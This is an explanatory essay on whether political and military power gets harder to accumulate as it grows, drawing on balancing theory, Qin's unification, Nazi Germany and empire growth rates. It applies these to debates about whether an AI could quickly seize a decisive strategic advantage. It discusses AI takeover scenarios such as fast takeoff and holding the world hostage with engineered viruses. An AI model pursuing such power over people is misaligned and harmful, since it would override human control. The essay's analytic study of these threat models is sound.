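# Why political and military power becomes harder to accumulate as it grows, and whether an AI agent could gain it quickly

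## What does it mean to say that power gets harder to gain as it grows?

In politics and international relations, power usually means the ability to get one's way when other people want something else. It seems to be hard to accumulate. A state that grows strong alarms its neighbours, who arm or ally against it (political scientists call this balancing), and it has to garrison every province it takes. A general who seizes a capital in one night may need years to deal with the officers and officials who could throw him out. Revolutionary and Napoleonic France beat five coalitions before losing to the sixth and seventh.

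People now cite the same pattern in arguments about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine much cleverer than any human might come to dominate the world, possibly very soon after someone built it. A natural reply is that states and dictators have never gained power that easily, and that a machine would meet the same resistance. Whether this reply succeeds depends a good deal on what "harder to gain" means.

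### Resources, control and shares

Most writers on AI takeover use "power" to mean resources, which an actor can have more or less of. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales 2024) takes its working definition from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, for whom power is roughly whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives". Bales's examples are money and general-purpose technology such as computing and energy generation. Soldiers, territory and followers also fit the definition.

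Power can also mean control over outcomes. Bales traces this sense to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1957 that one person has power over another to the extent that he can get the other to do what he would not otherwise do. Resources help with that but do not guarantee it. Vladimir Putin had one of the world's largest armies in 2022 and could not take Kyiv. Bales also points out that one party can gain resources without disempowering anyone else. He concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, which he thinks nobody has yet shown to be likely.

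An actor's resources can grow while its share of the total stays the same. If a country doubles its economy and its army over thirty years and its rivals do the same, its relative standing does not change. Dominance depends on an actor's share, which cannot exceed 100 percent. An actor with 1 percent of the world's resources can double its share six times, but at 64 percent it cannot double it again. Some slowing near the top therefore follows from arithmetic alone. This offers little reassurance, because by then the actor already has most of the world's resources.

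A coup can take only hours, but consolidating power afterward may take years. During consolidation, a new ruler removes the people and institutions able to depose him, and many coup leaders do not survive this period. Any estimate of how fast an AI could gain power therefore depends on whether it includes consolidation, and people who disagree about the speed are sometimes just measuring to different endpoints.

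### The argument in steps

With those terms in hand, the reply to Bostrom runs like this:

1. The more power an actor has, the more each further gain costs.
2. This held for states and for individual rulers.
3. An AI that sought power would face the same obstacles.
4. So an AI could not gain dominance quickly.

The evidence that power gets harder to gain as it grows comes from history, which needs careful reading because some people won a great deal of power quickly. Extending the claim to AI requires a separate assumption, because conquerors were slowed partly by being human and having to work through other humans, and it is an open question how much of that applies to an AI agent. Even if each gain in power takes more resources than the last, it need not take long, because the time also depends on how fast the actor can supply those resources.

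Whether an AI would want power is a separate question. Many arguments for AI risk rely on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals would all find power useful and so would tend to seek it. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences establishes a version of the thesis strong enough to support the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably. Someone could agree with both of them and still want to know what would happen if an AI system did try to gain power.

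### Bostrom's claim and Fodor's critique

Bostrom calls the position such a machine might reach a "decisive strategic advantage." The short reference entry on the term at the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines it as a superiority large enough for an agent to achieve complete world domination. Whether a technology gives this advantage depends on the agent's situation, so one that would have been enough in the year 1000 might be useless for the purpose today. The entry adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than a threat of destruction, since it may require safety from every present and future attack.

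Quillette (2024), a ten-year retrospective on the book, compared the first team to build a superintelligence with the United States in 1945, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It is debatable whether that monopoly gave the United States a decisive advantage. American bombers could destroy cities, but the United States did not control the world, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The United States might have been able to dominate the world had it tried, but it probably fell short of the stricter standard of being safe from future attack.

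Bostrom thought a leading project might gain a decisive strategic advantage mostly because of speed. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject, lays out the steps. The system eventually does most of the work of improving itself, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. From then on, the effort put into improvement grows with the system's ability, while the difficulty of further improvement does not grow much. Superintelligence then follows within minutes to years. If the time is short enough, a rival project a few months behind cannot catch up and governments cannot step in. Bostrom also expected the machine to gain "cognitive superpowers" in intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

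Bostrom also had an answer to part of the argument from history. The EA Forum post *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* quotes a passage in which he grants that large human organisations lose much of the benefit of their size to bureaucracy, leaks and employees with aims of their own. He thought an AI might avoid some of these losses, because its parts need not want anything different from what the whole system wants. This denies step 3 for at least one obstacle. But the post also notes that no government or corporation has yet taken over the world, which might suggest a limit on what any system can acquire.

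Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence*, a series of five posts from December 2018, is the fullest attack on this case from within effective altruism. It argues against quick dominance on the basis of science and engineering, and does not make the argument from history. None of the posts discusses how states became superpowers or how individuals seized countries, and they use "superpowers" only for the cognitive abilities Bostrom describes.

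In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, Fodor argues that Bostrom's reasons for expecting a fast takeoff are circular, because each is plausible only if one already assumes that some key part of the process is fast. One of these reasons is the "hardware overhang", the idea that a promising AI could leap ahead once someone gave it much more computing power. Fodor replies that researchers with a promising AI would already be running it on nearly the best hardware they could get. He adds that even a superintelligence that arrived suddenly would need new technologies to dominate anyone, and developing them would require experiments on physical, biological and social systems that more computation could not speed up. It would also need factories, energy, raw materials, and lawyers to get the permits. Fodor thinks all this would take many years or even decades.

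In a passage that comes close to politics, Fodor writes that a superintelligence could not ignore laws and officials until it had enough power to defy the world's governments, which would first require considerable military capabilities. This is a good point, but it is close to the opposite of step 1. If laws constrain an AI only until it is strong enough to break them, its early gains are the hard ones and later gains come more easily. Fodor is also arguing against a takeover in hours or days. In the comments under the post, he agrees that none of the obstacles is insuperable and says only that nobody could get past them "in a matter of days". Bostrom's range ran up to years, and five years is still very quick by the standards of empires.

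So the four-step argument is better read as a composite of things that critics of takeover scenarios say than as Fodor's own.

### One equation

A small equation makes it easier to see what people are disagreeing about. Let $P$ be an actor's power as resources, squeezed into a single number, and suppose that

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = kP^a$$

The constant $k$ sets the general pace of growth, and the exponent $a$ sets how much existing power helps in gaining more. If $a = 1$, every doubling takes the same time. If $a$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and if $a$ is above 1, each takes less time. The times below assume $k = 1$ per year and are invented for illustration.

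| Exponent $a$ | Time to grow from 1 to 100 | Time to grow from 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 666 years | 666,000 years |
| 0.5 | 18 years | 180 years |
| 1 | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 1.5 | 1.8 years | 0.18 years (about 66 days) |

With $a = 1.5$, the formula gives infinite power after exactly two years, so in any real process the exponent must eventually fall to 1 or below. The interesting question is at what level of power this happens.

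The table also shows that step 1 is ambiguous. "Each further gain costs more" could mean that each unit of power is harder to get than the last, which requires $a$ to be negative. Or it could mean only that each doubling takes longer than the last, which is true whenever $a$ is below 1. With $a = 0.5$, for example, an actor at 100 gains power ten times as fast in absolute terms as it did at 1, although it grows more slowly in proportion to its size. Much of the historical evidence that people cite for "diminishing returns to power" would fit either reading.

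The dividing line for dominance is $a = 1$. Suppose two rivals have the same $k$ and $a$, and one starts with more power. The ratio of the leader's power to the follower's grows if $a$ is above 1, stays constant if $a$ is exactly 1, and gradually shrinks toward 1 if $a$ is below 1. Critics of takeover scenarios need $a$ to be below 1 for an AI competing with everyone else, or at least to fall below 1 well before the AI is dominant.

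Even that would not be enough, because growth also depends on $k$. The post on Davis's review imagines a company that gets a potion that makes its employees do the same work ten times faster. According to the post, that company would take over the world unless the potion leaked or someone sold it to a rival. In the equation, the potion multiplies $k$ by ten. An actor with $a = 0.5$ and $k = 10$ gets from 1 to 100 in 1.8 years, the same time as an actor with $a = 1.5$ and no potion. So power can get harder to gain as it grows and still be gained very quickly, which means the four-step argument also needs a claim about pace. Fodor's points about experiments and factories are claims of that kind, and they would support the conclusion better than another example of an overstretched empire. The leak matters just as much, because once every company has the potion, they all grow faster and no company's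 share changes. This is why estimates of how large a lead an AI project would need depend so heavily on how quickly rivals can copy it.

In Bostrom's growth equation, the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort applied to improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays flat, the exponent is 1. If recalcitrance also rises, the exponent is lower. But the equation describes intelligence, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

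In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, Fodor objects that there may be no single quantity to put into such an equation. If intelligence is a mixture of many separate abilities, being good at one need not help in improving another, which undermines the argument for exponential growth. A commenter replied that several variables can reinforce one another, so a system of linked equations can also produce exponential growth. The commenter is right about the mathematics, since a linear system with one positive eigenvalue grows exponentially from almost any starting point. Fodor answered that the abilities could just as easily interfere with one another, and that Bostrom had not argued that they would reinforce one another. Neither Fodor nor the commenter had evidence about which would happen.

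The same doubt applies to $P$. The parts of power can reinforce each other, since money pays for soldiers, soldiers take territory, and territory yields taxes. But soldiers also cost money when they are not conquering anything, and they alarm neighbouring states. Combining all this into one number helps show what is in dispute, but is no use for prediction.

Invested money is the everyday case closest to $a = 1$. At 5 percent interest, 1,000 dollars takes about 14 years to double, and so does a million. The investor buys a share in other people's work, they sell it willingly, and nobody forms an alliance to stop the investor. This holds over an enormous range of sums, but it breaks down for very large ones, because a fund that owns much of a market moves prices against itself whenever it trades. An army, by contrast, can add to its own strength only if it captures something worth more than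 the resources used to capture it.

This is why it matters how an AI would grow. Bales describes two feedback loops that could speed up AI progress: AI tools help people build better AI tools, and profits from AI pay for research that leads to more profit. He adds that diminishing returns could undermine both. An AI that gained resources mainly through research and trade might have an exponent more like an investor's until it was quite large, whereas one that had to coerce people would probably have the exponent of states and rulers much sooner.

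Exponential growth can also hold at one scale and fail at a larger one. In the comments on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a reader called Denkenberger suggested that self-replicating nanotechnology with a doubling time of 100 seconds could produce a million intercontinental missiles in about two hours, extracting the uranium for the warheads from the sea. Another reader calculated that a single bomb would take 18 cubic kilometres of seawater. The figures in the comment actually give about 1.8, but a million bombs would still need roughly half the Mediterranean. The doubling works only until the uranium runs out. Denkenberger granted the point and suggested instead that a superintelligence could hold the world hostage with engineered viruses. Viruses need hardly any raw material, but a superintelligence that can threaten destruction may still be vulnerable to attack, and so may lack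 a decisive strategic advantage.

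## Do other states combine against one that is growing?

The most familiar argument that power gets harder to gain as it grows is that other states will combine against whoever is winning. Suppose there are seven equally strong states, each able to reach all the others. One attacks a neighbour and absorbs it, doubling its strength. The remaining five can see that any of them might be next, so they raise taxes, train more soldiers and sign alliances. If all five stand together, the conqueror's second war will be much harder than its first, because it will be two against five instead of one against one.

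Political scientists call arming against a rival "internal balancing" and forming alliances against it "external balancing". Internal balancing includes copying methods that a rival has won with, such as conscription or better artillery. In the growth equation $dP/dt = kP^a$, balancing is a reason to expect $a$ to fall as $P$ rises.

The standard version of the theory comes from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) quotes his summary that in international politics "success leads to failure". Waltz assumed only that no government stands above the states and that the states want to survive. He thought that states looking after their own safety would restore a balance whenever something upset it, even if none of them aimed to.

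Waltz argued that states balance against power, but Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that they balance against threat, which depends on a state's power, how close it is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. Walt's theory explains why Western Europe allied with the United States after 1945 against the weaker Soviet Union, whose army was much closer.

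Walt's version fits more of the alliances that states make, but the balancing it describes offers less protection against domination. If states ally against whoever frightens them most, some of them will side with a distant, very powerful state against a threatening neighbour, and so make the powerful state stronger. For this reason Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, count an action as balancing only if it aims to check a state that could come to dominate the whole system. They call joining such a state against a local rival "bandwagoning", or siding with the stronger party.

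### Why a coalition may not form

A coalition that stops a conqueror makes every surviving state safer, including those that sent no soldiers. Each government would therefore rather let the others fight, so a coalition that all of them want may never form. Kaufman and colleagues describe a common expectation that this free-rider problem will be worst among distant states. A neighbour of the conqueror is the most likely next victim and can fight from its own defences, whereas a distant state has to pay to move an army and may never be attacked.

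Some states join the stronger side instead, which is called bandwagoning. A weak state may do this because it would be destroyed if it resisted and its army would not change the outcome. Schweller's "Bandwagoning for Profit" describes another motive, the hope of a share in the spoils. He pointed out that bandwagoning produces positive feedback, because each state that joins the conqueror makes it stronger and gives the next one more reason to join, whereas balancing against the conqueror produces negative feedback. The same early victory could therefore set off either process, and it is hard to tell in advance which.

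Even governments that are willing to fight have to agree on whom to fight. Several states may be expanding at once, and defeating the strongest may let another take its place. Governments also have to trust their allies, who might make a separate peace, or send troops to help and then refuse to withdraw them. A conqueror can make agreement and trust harder by promising one state part of another's territory or by bribing ministers.

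### Evidence from outside Europe

Most of the evidence for balancing comes from Europe after about 1500, where the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler all failed to dominate the continent. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) reports eight case studies from elsewhere, covering more than 2,000 years of international politics, and finds them inconsistent with any theory that predicts a general tendency toward balance.

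The book by Kaufman and colleagues presents the cases in detail, including Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BC, Persia and the Greek city-states, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The editors write that the outcome "over and over again" was hegemony. They then asked whether states had tried to balance but lost to something stronger, instead of rejecting the theory based on the outcomes alone.

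This distinction matters for the claim that power gets harder to gain as it grows. Even a coalition that fails makes conquest harder, because the conqueror has to fight it. So the claim could be true even in a system that one state ends up dominating. The political scientist Daniel Nexon drew a similar line in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a Duck of Minerva blog post about his review of four books on the subject. He concluded that the stronger variants of the theory are not consistent with the evidence, and that a weak variant might be, but only if it separates Waltz's mechanisms from his predictions about how whole systems turn out.

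There are two reasons not to read too much into the eight cases. First, people remember and study the regions where a great empire arose, so the cases may overstate how often that happens. The editors tried to address this by also checking their claims against a larger dataset covering most of known international history. Second, they set a fairly low standard for hegemony, defining it as effective control over another state's foreign policy and treating it as a matter of how much of the system one state controls. Rome counts, although it had the Parthian Empire next door. Hegemony in this sense falls well short of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Still, Waltz had claimed that hegemony leads to balance in every century we know about, and a few exceptions are enough to refute that claim.

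Of the explanations Kaufman and colleagues consider for why Europe turned out differently, two seem especially useful. One is administrative capacity. A state that can tax and conscript the people it conquers can use those resources for its next conquest. Without that capacity, it has only gained more territory to guard. The other is that new powers kept entering the European system from its edges, notably Russia and later the United States. A would-be conqueror that had beaten every state in the middle of the continent then had to face a large power that had not been part of the earlier contest.

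Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, adds that Europe's early conquerors were not very effective. Between about 1500 and 1650, the French crown and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed on very bad terms, and sold public offices. Both were constantly close to bankruptcy, and their wars tended to gain them little. If she is right, Europe stayed divided partly because of bad public finance, and balancing gets too much credit.

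### Armies alarm states more than navies do

Even in Europe, states balanced against only some leading powers. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) reports that the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. So there seems to be a threshold below which a state can become the strongest on the continent without meeting much organised opposition.

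Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined coalitions over the last five centuries and found that states often combined against a leading power in Europe, but did so much less often in the global maritime system. When power at sea became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it.

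Their explanation is that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. Their navies can blockade a rival's ports but cannot occupy its capital. Britain built the largest empire in history in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and although it fought many wars with France, the great powers never combined against it as they did against Napoleon. People in India did see Britain as a threat to their territory, but they could not organise a coalition of great powers.

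An actor that grows by trade, or at the expense of people who cannot fight back effectively, may get very large before anyone able to stop it wants to. It is less clear whether it could then use that position to control the other great powers, which Britain never managed to do.

### Qin and its six rivals, 356–221 BC

China before its unification is probably the clearest case of balancing that worked for a long time and then failed. Hui counts more than three centuries in which one state after another tried to dominate and could not. An alliance led by the state of Qi stopped Chu in 656 BC. When Wei attacked its neighbours in the mid-fourth century BC, Qi intervened and defeated it decisively.

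Qin, in the far west, was at first one of the weaker large states. Beginning in 356 BC, its rulers replaced the nobility with a hierarchy of appointed officials that reached down to individual villages. They gave land to registered men, taxed away almost everything above subsistence, and introduced universal conscription, with land and honours for soldiers who won and torture or death for those who ran away. Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BC. From 356 to 221 BC, it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of the 51.

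By Hui's count, other states responded to these 51 wars with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances. The other three defeated Qin, but not badly enough to stop its rise. The Chinese knew the idea of balancing and called it *hezong*, the uniting of the weaker states against the strong one. But the six rivals (Han, Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and Qi) had their own ambitions, and in 27 of the 95 wars they attacked one another. Qin often invaded a state that was already fighting someone else.

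The six were also slow to recognise which state was the danger. People could see that someone might unify China, and The American Interest's *How China Was Ruled* (2008) describes Confucian thinkers of the period arguing that the unifier ought to win by virtue. But for decades Qi looked at least as threatening as Qin, which caught up with Qi only in 288 BC. Qin then helped direct balancing efforts against Qi, and an alliance crushed it in 284 BC. In a sense balancing worked, since a coalition brought down an aspiring hegemon. But Qi's defeat also removed one of the states best able to resist Qin, and Han and Wei had lost their best troops nine years earlier.

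Even after that, the remaining states did not combine. When Qin wanted to invade Chu in 279 BC, it asked Zhao for a peace agreement to protect its rear. Zhao agreed, and Chu lost the western half of its territory. Zhao fought only when Qin attacked it in 262 BC. It held out for two years, but then Qin bribed officials at Zhao's court to have its capable commander dismissed, and Zhao suffered a crushing defeat.

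Qin also lied a great deal. In 312 BC it faced an alliance of Qi and Chu, then the two strongest states, and offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory to abandon Qi. He did, and Qin handed over only 6. The furious king attacked Qin twice without help from Qi. He was defeated both times and lost 600 *li* of his own territory.

By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and Hui judges that all six rivals together could no longer match it. She warns that this did not make Qin's victory inevitable, since an alliance still defeated it ten years later. But by then a coalition would probably lose, so joining one was a poor way to survive, and Han and Wei began ceding land without a fight.

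For more than a century Qin had taken territory in small pieces, using each one as a base for the next. In 236 BC it switched to rapid conquest. The strategist Li Si had warned the king that if Qin moved slowly, the other states might recover and form another alliance. Qin conquered Han in 230 BC, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. The six conquests took nine years but followed 126 years of preparation. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, though the Han dynasty then rebuilt the empire using much of Qin's administrative system.

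Hui thinks that Napoleon came close to conquering Europe as Qin had conquered its rivals, and her comparison helps explain why he failed. Napoleon's allies supplied half of the 600,000 troops he mobilised against Russia in 1812, and they could change sides. The king of Qin reportedly sent as many men against Chu, all drawn from his own population, though ancient figures of this kind may be inflated. Qin also slaughtered defeated armies so that its enemies could not recover, whereas Napoleon needed his defeated enemies as allies and left Prussia and Austria able to rebuild the forces they later used against him.

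### Germany, 1938–45

Hitler's Germany expanded much faster than Qin. German troops entered Austria in March 1938. That September, Britain, France and Italy agreed at Munich to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the border region that contained most of Czechoslovakia's fortifications. In March 1939 Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands without a battle. It conquered Poland in five weeks that autumn, and Denmark and Norway in the spring of 1940. It then conquered the Low Countries and France, though the attack on France was a gamble that could easily have failed. France signed an armistice on 22 June 1940, 27 months after the takeover of Austria.

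Some of these gains helped Germany make later ones. Germany took over the Czech arms industry, and three of the ten armoured divisions that attacked in the west in May 1940 relied heavily on Czech-built tanks. Germany was better off acquiring the tanks before fighting France than facing them in Czech hands.

All the usual obstacles slowed the coalition against Hitler. Until he occupied Prague, he could claim he only wanted to bring German-speakers into one state, and British and French leaders hoped he meant it. Poland used the Munich crisis to take a strip of Czechoslovakia for itself. In the summer of 1939 Britain, France and the Soviet Union discussed an alliance, but none of them trusted the others much, and Poland would not let Soviet troops onto its territory. Stalin signed a pact with Hitler in August, took eastern Poland in September, and supplied Germany with grain and oil for most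 of the next two years. Denmark and Norway relied on neutrality.

Britain and France did declare war over Poland, which was balancing in Waltz's sense, but almost 18 months after Germany took over Austria. Britain also kept fighting after France fell, and in March 1941 the United States began to supply it on a large scale under the Lend-Lease Act. But the two strongest members of the eventual coalition, the Soviet Union and the United States, entered the war because they were attacked. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, and Hitler declared war on the United States four days later.

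Hui notes that critics of balance-of-power theory do not count resistance to a direct attack as balancing. By that standard, Germany's defeat supports the theory less than people tend to assume, because Hitler's own actions did so much to create the coalition against him. A coalition might have formed even without his mistakes, since American aid to Britain was growing well before December 1941. But nobody knows whether the United States would have sent an army to Europe, or whether Stalin would have attacked first.

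Once the coalition had formed, it took another 41 months to win. It survived that long because Germany could not conquer its main members. The English Channel protected Britain, and the Atlantic protected the United States. The Soviet Union lost a huge area, but it moved many of its factories east and kept fighting from the rest. Together the three had far more people and industry than Germany could capture. Norway and Belgium were also on the winning side, but they spent most of the war under occupation.

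### The race between conquest and coordination

The seven imaginary states show how speed and the usefulness of conquests interact. Suppose the conqueror defeats the others one at a time and can use a fraction $f$ of the strength of each state it takes. After $n$ conquests its strength is $1 + fn$, and the surviving states have $6 - n$ between them. Once $n$ is greater than $5/(1+f)$, the conqueror is stronger than all the survivors together, so a coalition comes too late even if every one of them joins.

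| Usable share of each conquest ($f$) | Conquests needed to outweigh all survivors | Time if each takes 10 years | Time if each takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 30 years | 1 year |
| Half | 4 | 40 years | 16 months |
| None | 6, when no rivals are left | 60 years | 2 years |

The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out geography, luck and allies who join the conqueror. But it shows why knowing that states balance against a growing power is not enough to predict whether they will stop it. Suppose governments need two years to recognise a threat, negotiate and mobilise. They have plenty of time against a conqueror who needs ten years for each victory, but they are too late against one who needs four months and can use at least half of what he takes, even though they balanced as the theory predicts. They have to coordinate quickly relative to the pace of conquest, and the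 same would apply to rivals of an AI project.

Germany's early conquests resemble those of the conqueror in the right-hand column. It took most of western and central Europe in 27 months, and almost four years passed between its takeover of Austria and the American entry into the war. Germany lost because the states beyond its reach were stronger than everything it had captured, whereas in the model every state is within reach. Qin's China was closer to the model, since no outside power of comparable size came to rescue the other six states.

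But Qin expanded slowly enough for most of its rise that its neighbours kept worrying about other enemies, and it sped up only when they could no longer stop it. An intermediate pace may be the most dangerous for a conqueror, because it is fast enough to frighten other states but too slow to finish before they react. Napoleon's France fits this description fairly well. Hui argues that the French Revolution's reforms were so new that they made France an unmistakable threat, whereas Qin's reforms looked like a more thorough version of what its neighbours had already tried.

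The time a coalition needs also varies. States that already have an alliance, a shared view of what would count as aggression, and a common command can respond much faster than states that start negotiating after the first invasion. The alliance that drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River in 247 BC was the only one against Qin with a unified command, under a general from Wei. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

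## Does size itself make further growth more costly?

Even if its six rivals had never allied against it, Qin would still have had to feed armies farther and farther from home and govern people who did not want to be its subjects. Burdens like these could make growth harder for a large state even when no other states combine against it. But large states also have advantages over small ones, and it is not obvious which effect is bigger.

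### Distance

The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed in 1962 that a country's military strength is greatest at its home base and declines as its forces move away. He called the rate of decline the loss-of-strength gradient. The simplest reason for the decline is supply. Suppose a pack animal eats a tenth of a full load each day and finds nothing to graze on. It also eats on the way back, so an army one day's march from its stores receives 80 percent of each load. An army four days away receives 20 percent, and one five days away receives nothing.

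*Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) describes the diagram Boulding used, which places two countries at points on a line. Each country's strength slopes downward with distance from home, and the two are equally strong where the slopes cross. In an invented example, country A has a strength of 100 at home and country B has 60. They are 1,000 kilometres apart, and each loses one unit of strength every 10 kilometres from home. They are equally strong 700 kilometres from A, where each has a strength of 30. A would need a home strength of more than 160 to overpower B in B's capital.

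The gradient helps explain how a weak country can survive far from a strong one, but it does not show that growth gets harder with size. In the example, every 10 units A adds to its home strength move the point of equality 50 kilometres closer to B, however strong A already is. A larger state also tends to have less frontier to defend for its area. If a roughly circular state doubles its radius, its area quadruples while its frontier only doubles, so it has twice as many soldiers per kilometre of frontier if it raises them evenly from all its land. Distance makes growth progressively harder mainly for a state that keeps drawing its strength from its original core. As with the administrative capacity that Kaufman and colleagues emphasise, a lot depends on whether conquered land supplies its own soldiers and taxes.

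States can make the gradient less steep with railways, ships and bases close to the fighting. According to the article in Military Strategy Magazine, Boulding thought it made much more sense for the United States to station forces in Europe than to increase its total force, especially its nuclear force. He later came to think that distance was losing its importance. One reply is that better transport also helps the defender, who still has the shorter journey. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that scholars who forget the gradient misjudge the relative strength of two countries.

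Distance may matter even more when starting a fight has a fixed cost. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* combines Boulding's gradient with economies of scale in violence in one model and tests it in an experiment. As the model predicted, raising the fixed cost of entering a conflict made each side more likely to end up with a territory that the other left alone. However, players in an experiment risk much less than governments do.

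### When expansion stops paying

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), the political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that a state tries to expand until the marginal cost of further change, from distance and everything else, equals or exceeds the marginal benefit. Suppose a state can conquer four provinces, each worth 20 in taxes. The nearest costs 5 to take and hold, the next 10, the third 20 and the fourth 40. The state gains from the first two, breaks even on the third, and leaves the fourth alone.

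The rule predicts when a state will stop expanding, given its costs, but the example only assumes that those costs rise. If the first conquest supplies horses or iron that lower the cost of the second, the same rule predicts that the state will continue. A new weapon can also restart expansion that had stopped for decades. Gilpin's limit depends partly on motives, because rulers differ in what they count as a benefit. A ruler who wants conquest for its own sake will continue well past the point where a ruler who wants revenue would stop.

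Gilpin also thought that a dominant state would find its position increasingly expensive to keep. Its military and economic methods spread to rivals, and its own citizens get used to consuming more. The cost of defending its position then tends to grow faster than the income that pays for it.

The historian Paul Kennedy made a similar argument in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). He called it "imperial overstretch" when a state has more interests and obligations than it can defend at once. As such a state's share of world production falls, it has to spend more of its income on the military to keep the same commitments. That leaves less for investment, so it grows more slowly and its share falls further. Britain around 1900 still had colonies and shipping routes to protect worldwide, but the United States and Germany had been catching up with or overtaking its industry.

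Kennedy thought that the United States was also at risk of overstretch. The Soviet Union, which spent a much larger share of its economy on its military, broke up four years after his book came out, leaving the United States without a comparable rival. The Soviet case supports the idea that overstretch weakens large powers, but it suggests that overstretch is hard to predict, even for a historian who has studied five centuries of examples.

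*Russia's imperial overstretch*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, treats expansion followed by retreat as a rule, at least in the West, where the maritime empires of Spain, France and Britain all eventually withdrew to their home territories. This is weak evidence that size makes further growth harder. Britain held most of its empire for generations, and the problems that made it hard to keep in 1947 may not have hindered its expansion in 1847. Overstretch works through investment and relative economic decline, which usually take decades. It seems to explain why states lose dominance better than why they fail to gain it.

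### Diversity

Aristotle remarked that a very populous city can rarely be well governed (cited in Moriguchi and Sng 2022). In the 1990s, the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore modeled a version of this idea. In their model, a larger country can spread the cost of a government, an army and a legal system over more taxpayers, but its people also differ more in what they want from the government, so the average citizen is less satisfied with it.

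Suppose running a government costs the same amount whatever the country's size, and imagine people spread evenly along a line according to their preferences. The government sits in the middle of its own stretch of the line. If a country has size $s$, the average distance between a citizen and the government is $s/4$. With a fixed cost of 100 and a cost of 1 per unit of distance, the average cost per person is

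$$\frac{100}{s} + \frac{s}{4}$$

At size 10 this comes to 12.5. At size 20 it falls to its minimum of 10, and at size 40 it is 12.5 again. A country of size 80 costs each person about 21, because the savings on government have almost run out while the disagreements keep growing. (The numbers are invented.)

Alesina and Spolaore concluded that democratisation leads to secessions, and that the number of countries should rise as international trade gets freer. A small country has less need for a large home market if it can sell to the whole world. Their model is quite a good fit for the late twentieth century, when many colonies and republics chose independence.

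But the optimum describes what citizens would prefer. A dictator who can ignore the second term in the formula would like to rule everyone, because the first term keeps falling as the country grows. His subjects can still make their disagreement costly to him by evading taxes or rebelling, which forces him to pay for police and garrisons. How much this limits him depends on how well they can resist. (Copies of a single AI might disagree with one another much less than human officials do.) The range of country sizes today also suggests that the limit varies. Moriguchi and Sng point out that Russia has almost 40 million times the land area of Vatican City.

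### How fast empires grew and how long they lasted

If size made growth harder, empires should grow more slowly as they get larger. We can check this against the areas of empires, which the political scientist Rein Taagepera spent decades measuring on maps in historical atlases. The areas below are from his *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997), and the growth rates are calculated from them.

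| Empire and period | Area (million km²) | Average gain per year (km²) | Time to double at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliphate, 632–655 | 2.1 to 6.4 | 190,000 | 14 years |
| Caliphate, 655–720 | 6.4 to 11.1 | 72,000 | 82 years |
| Mongols, 1206–1227 | 4 to 13.5 | 450,000 | 12 years |
| Mongols, 1227–1294 | 13.5 to 23.5 | 150,000 | 84 years |
| Britain, 1750–1800 | 3.9 to 8 | 82,000 | 48 years |
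| Britain, 1800–1850 | 8 to 23 | 300,000 | 33 years |
| Britain, 1850–1920 | 23 to 35.5 | 180,000 | 112 years |

The Caliphate's and the Mongols' expansion slowed greatly, both in land added per year and in proportion to their size. This would fit even the strict reading of "harder to gain", in which $a$ is below zero in the growth equation $dP/dt = kP^a$. Britain's empire, by contrast, grew faster between 1800 and 1850 than in the previous half-century, although it started twice as large, and it slowed only after 1850.

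These figures are about land, though, and land is a poor measure of power. Taagepera notes that many of the largest empires owed their size to deserts, steppe and tundra. Much of the land Britain added before 1850 was in Canada and Australia, where few people lived. In 800, China's Tang empire had about 50 million people, while the Caliphate had about 34 million on a much larger area. An empire's growth may also slow because it has already taken the worthwhile land nearby, or because of a succession dispute. The table cannot separate these causes from the effects of size itself.

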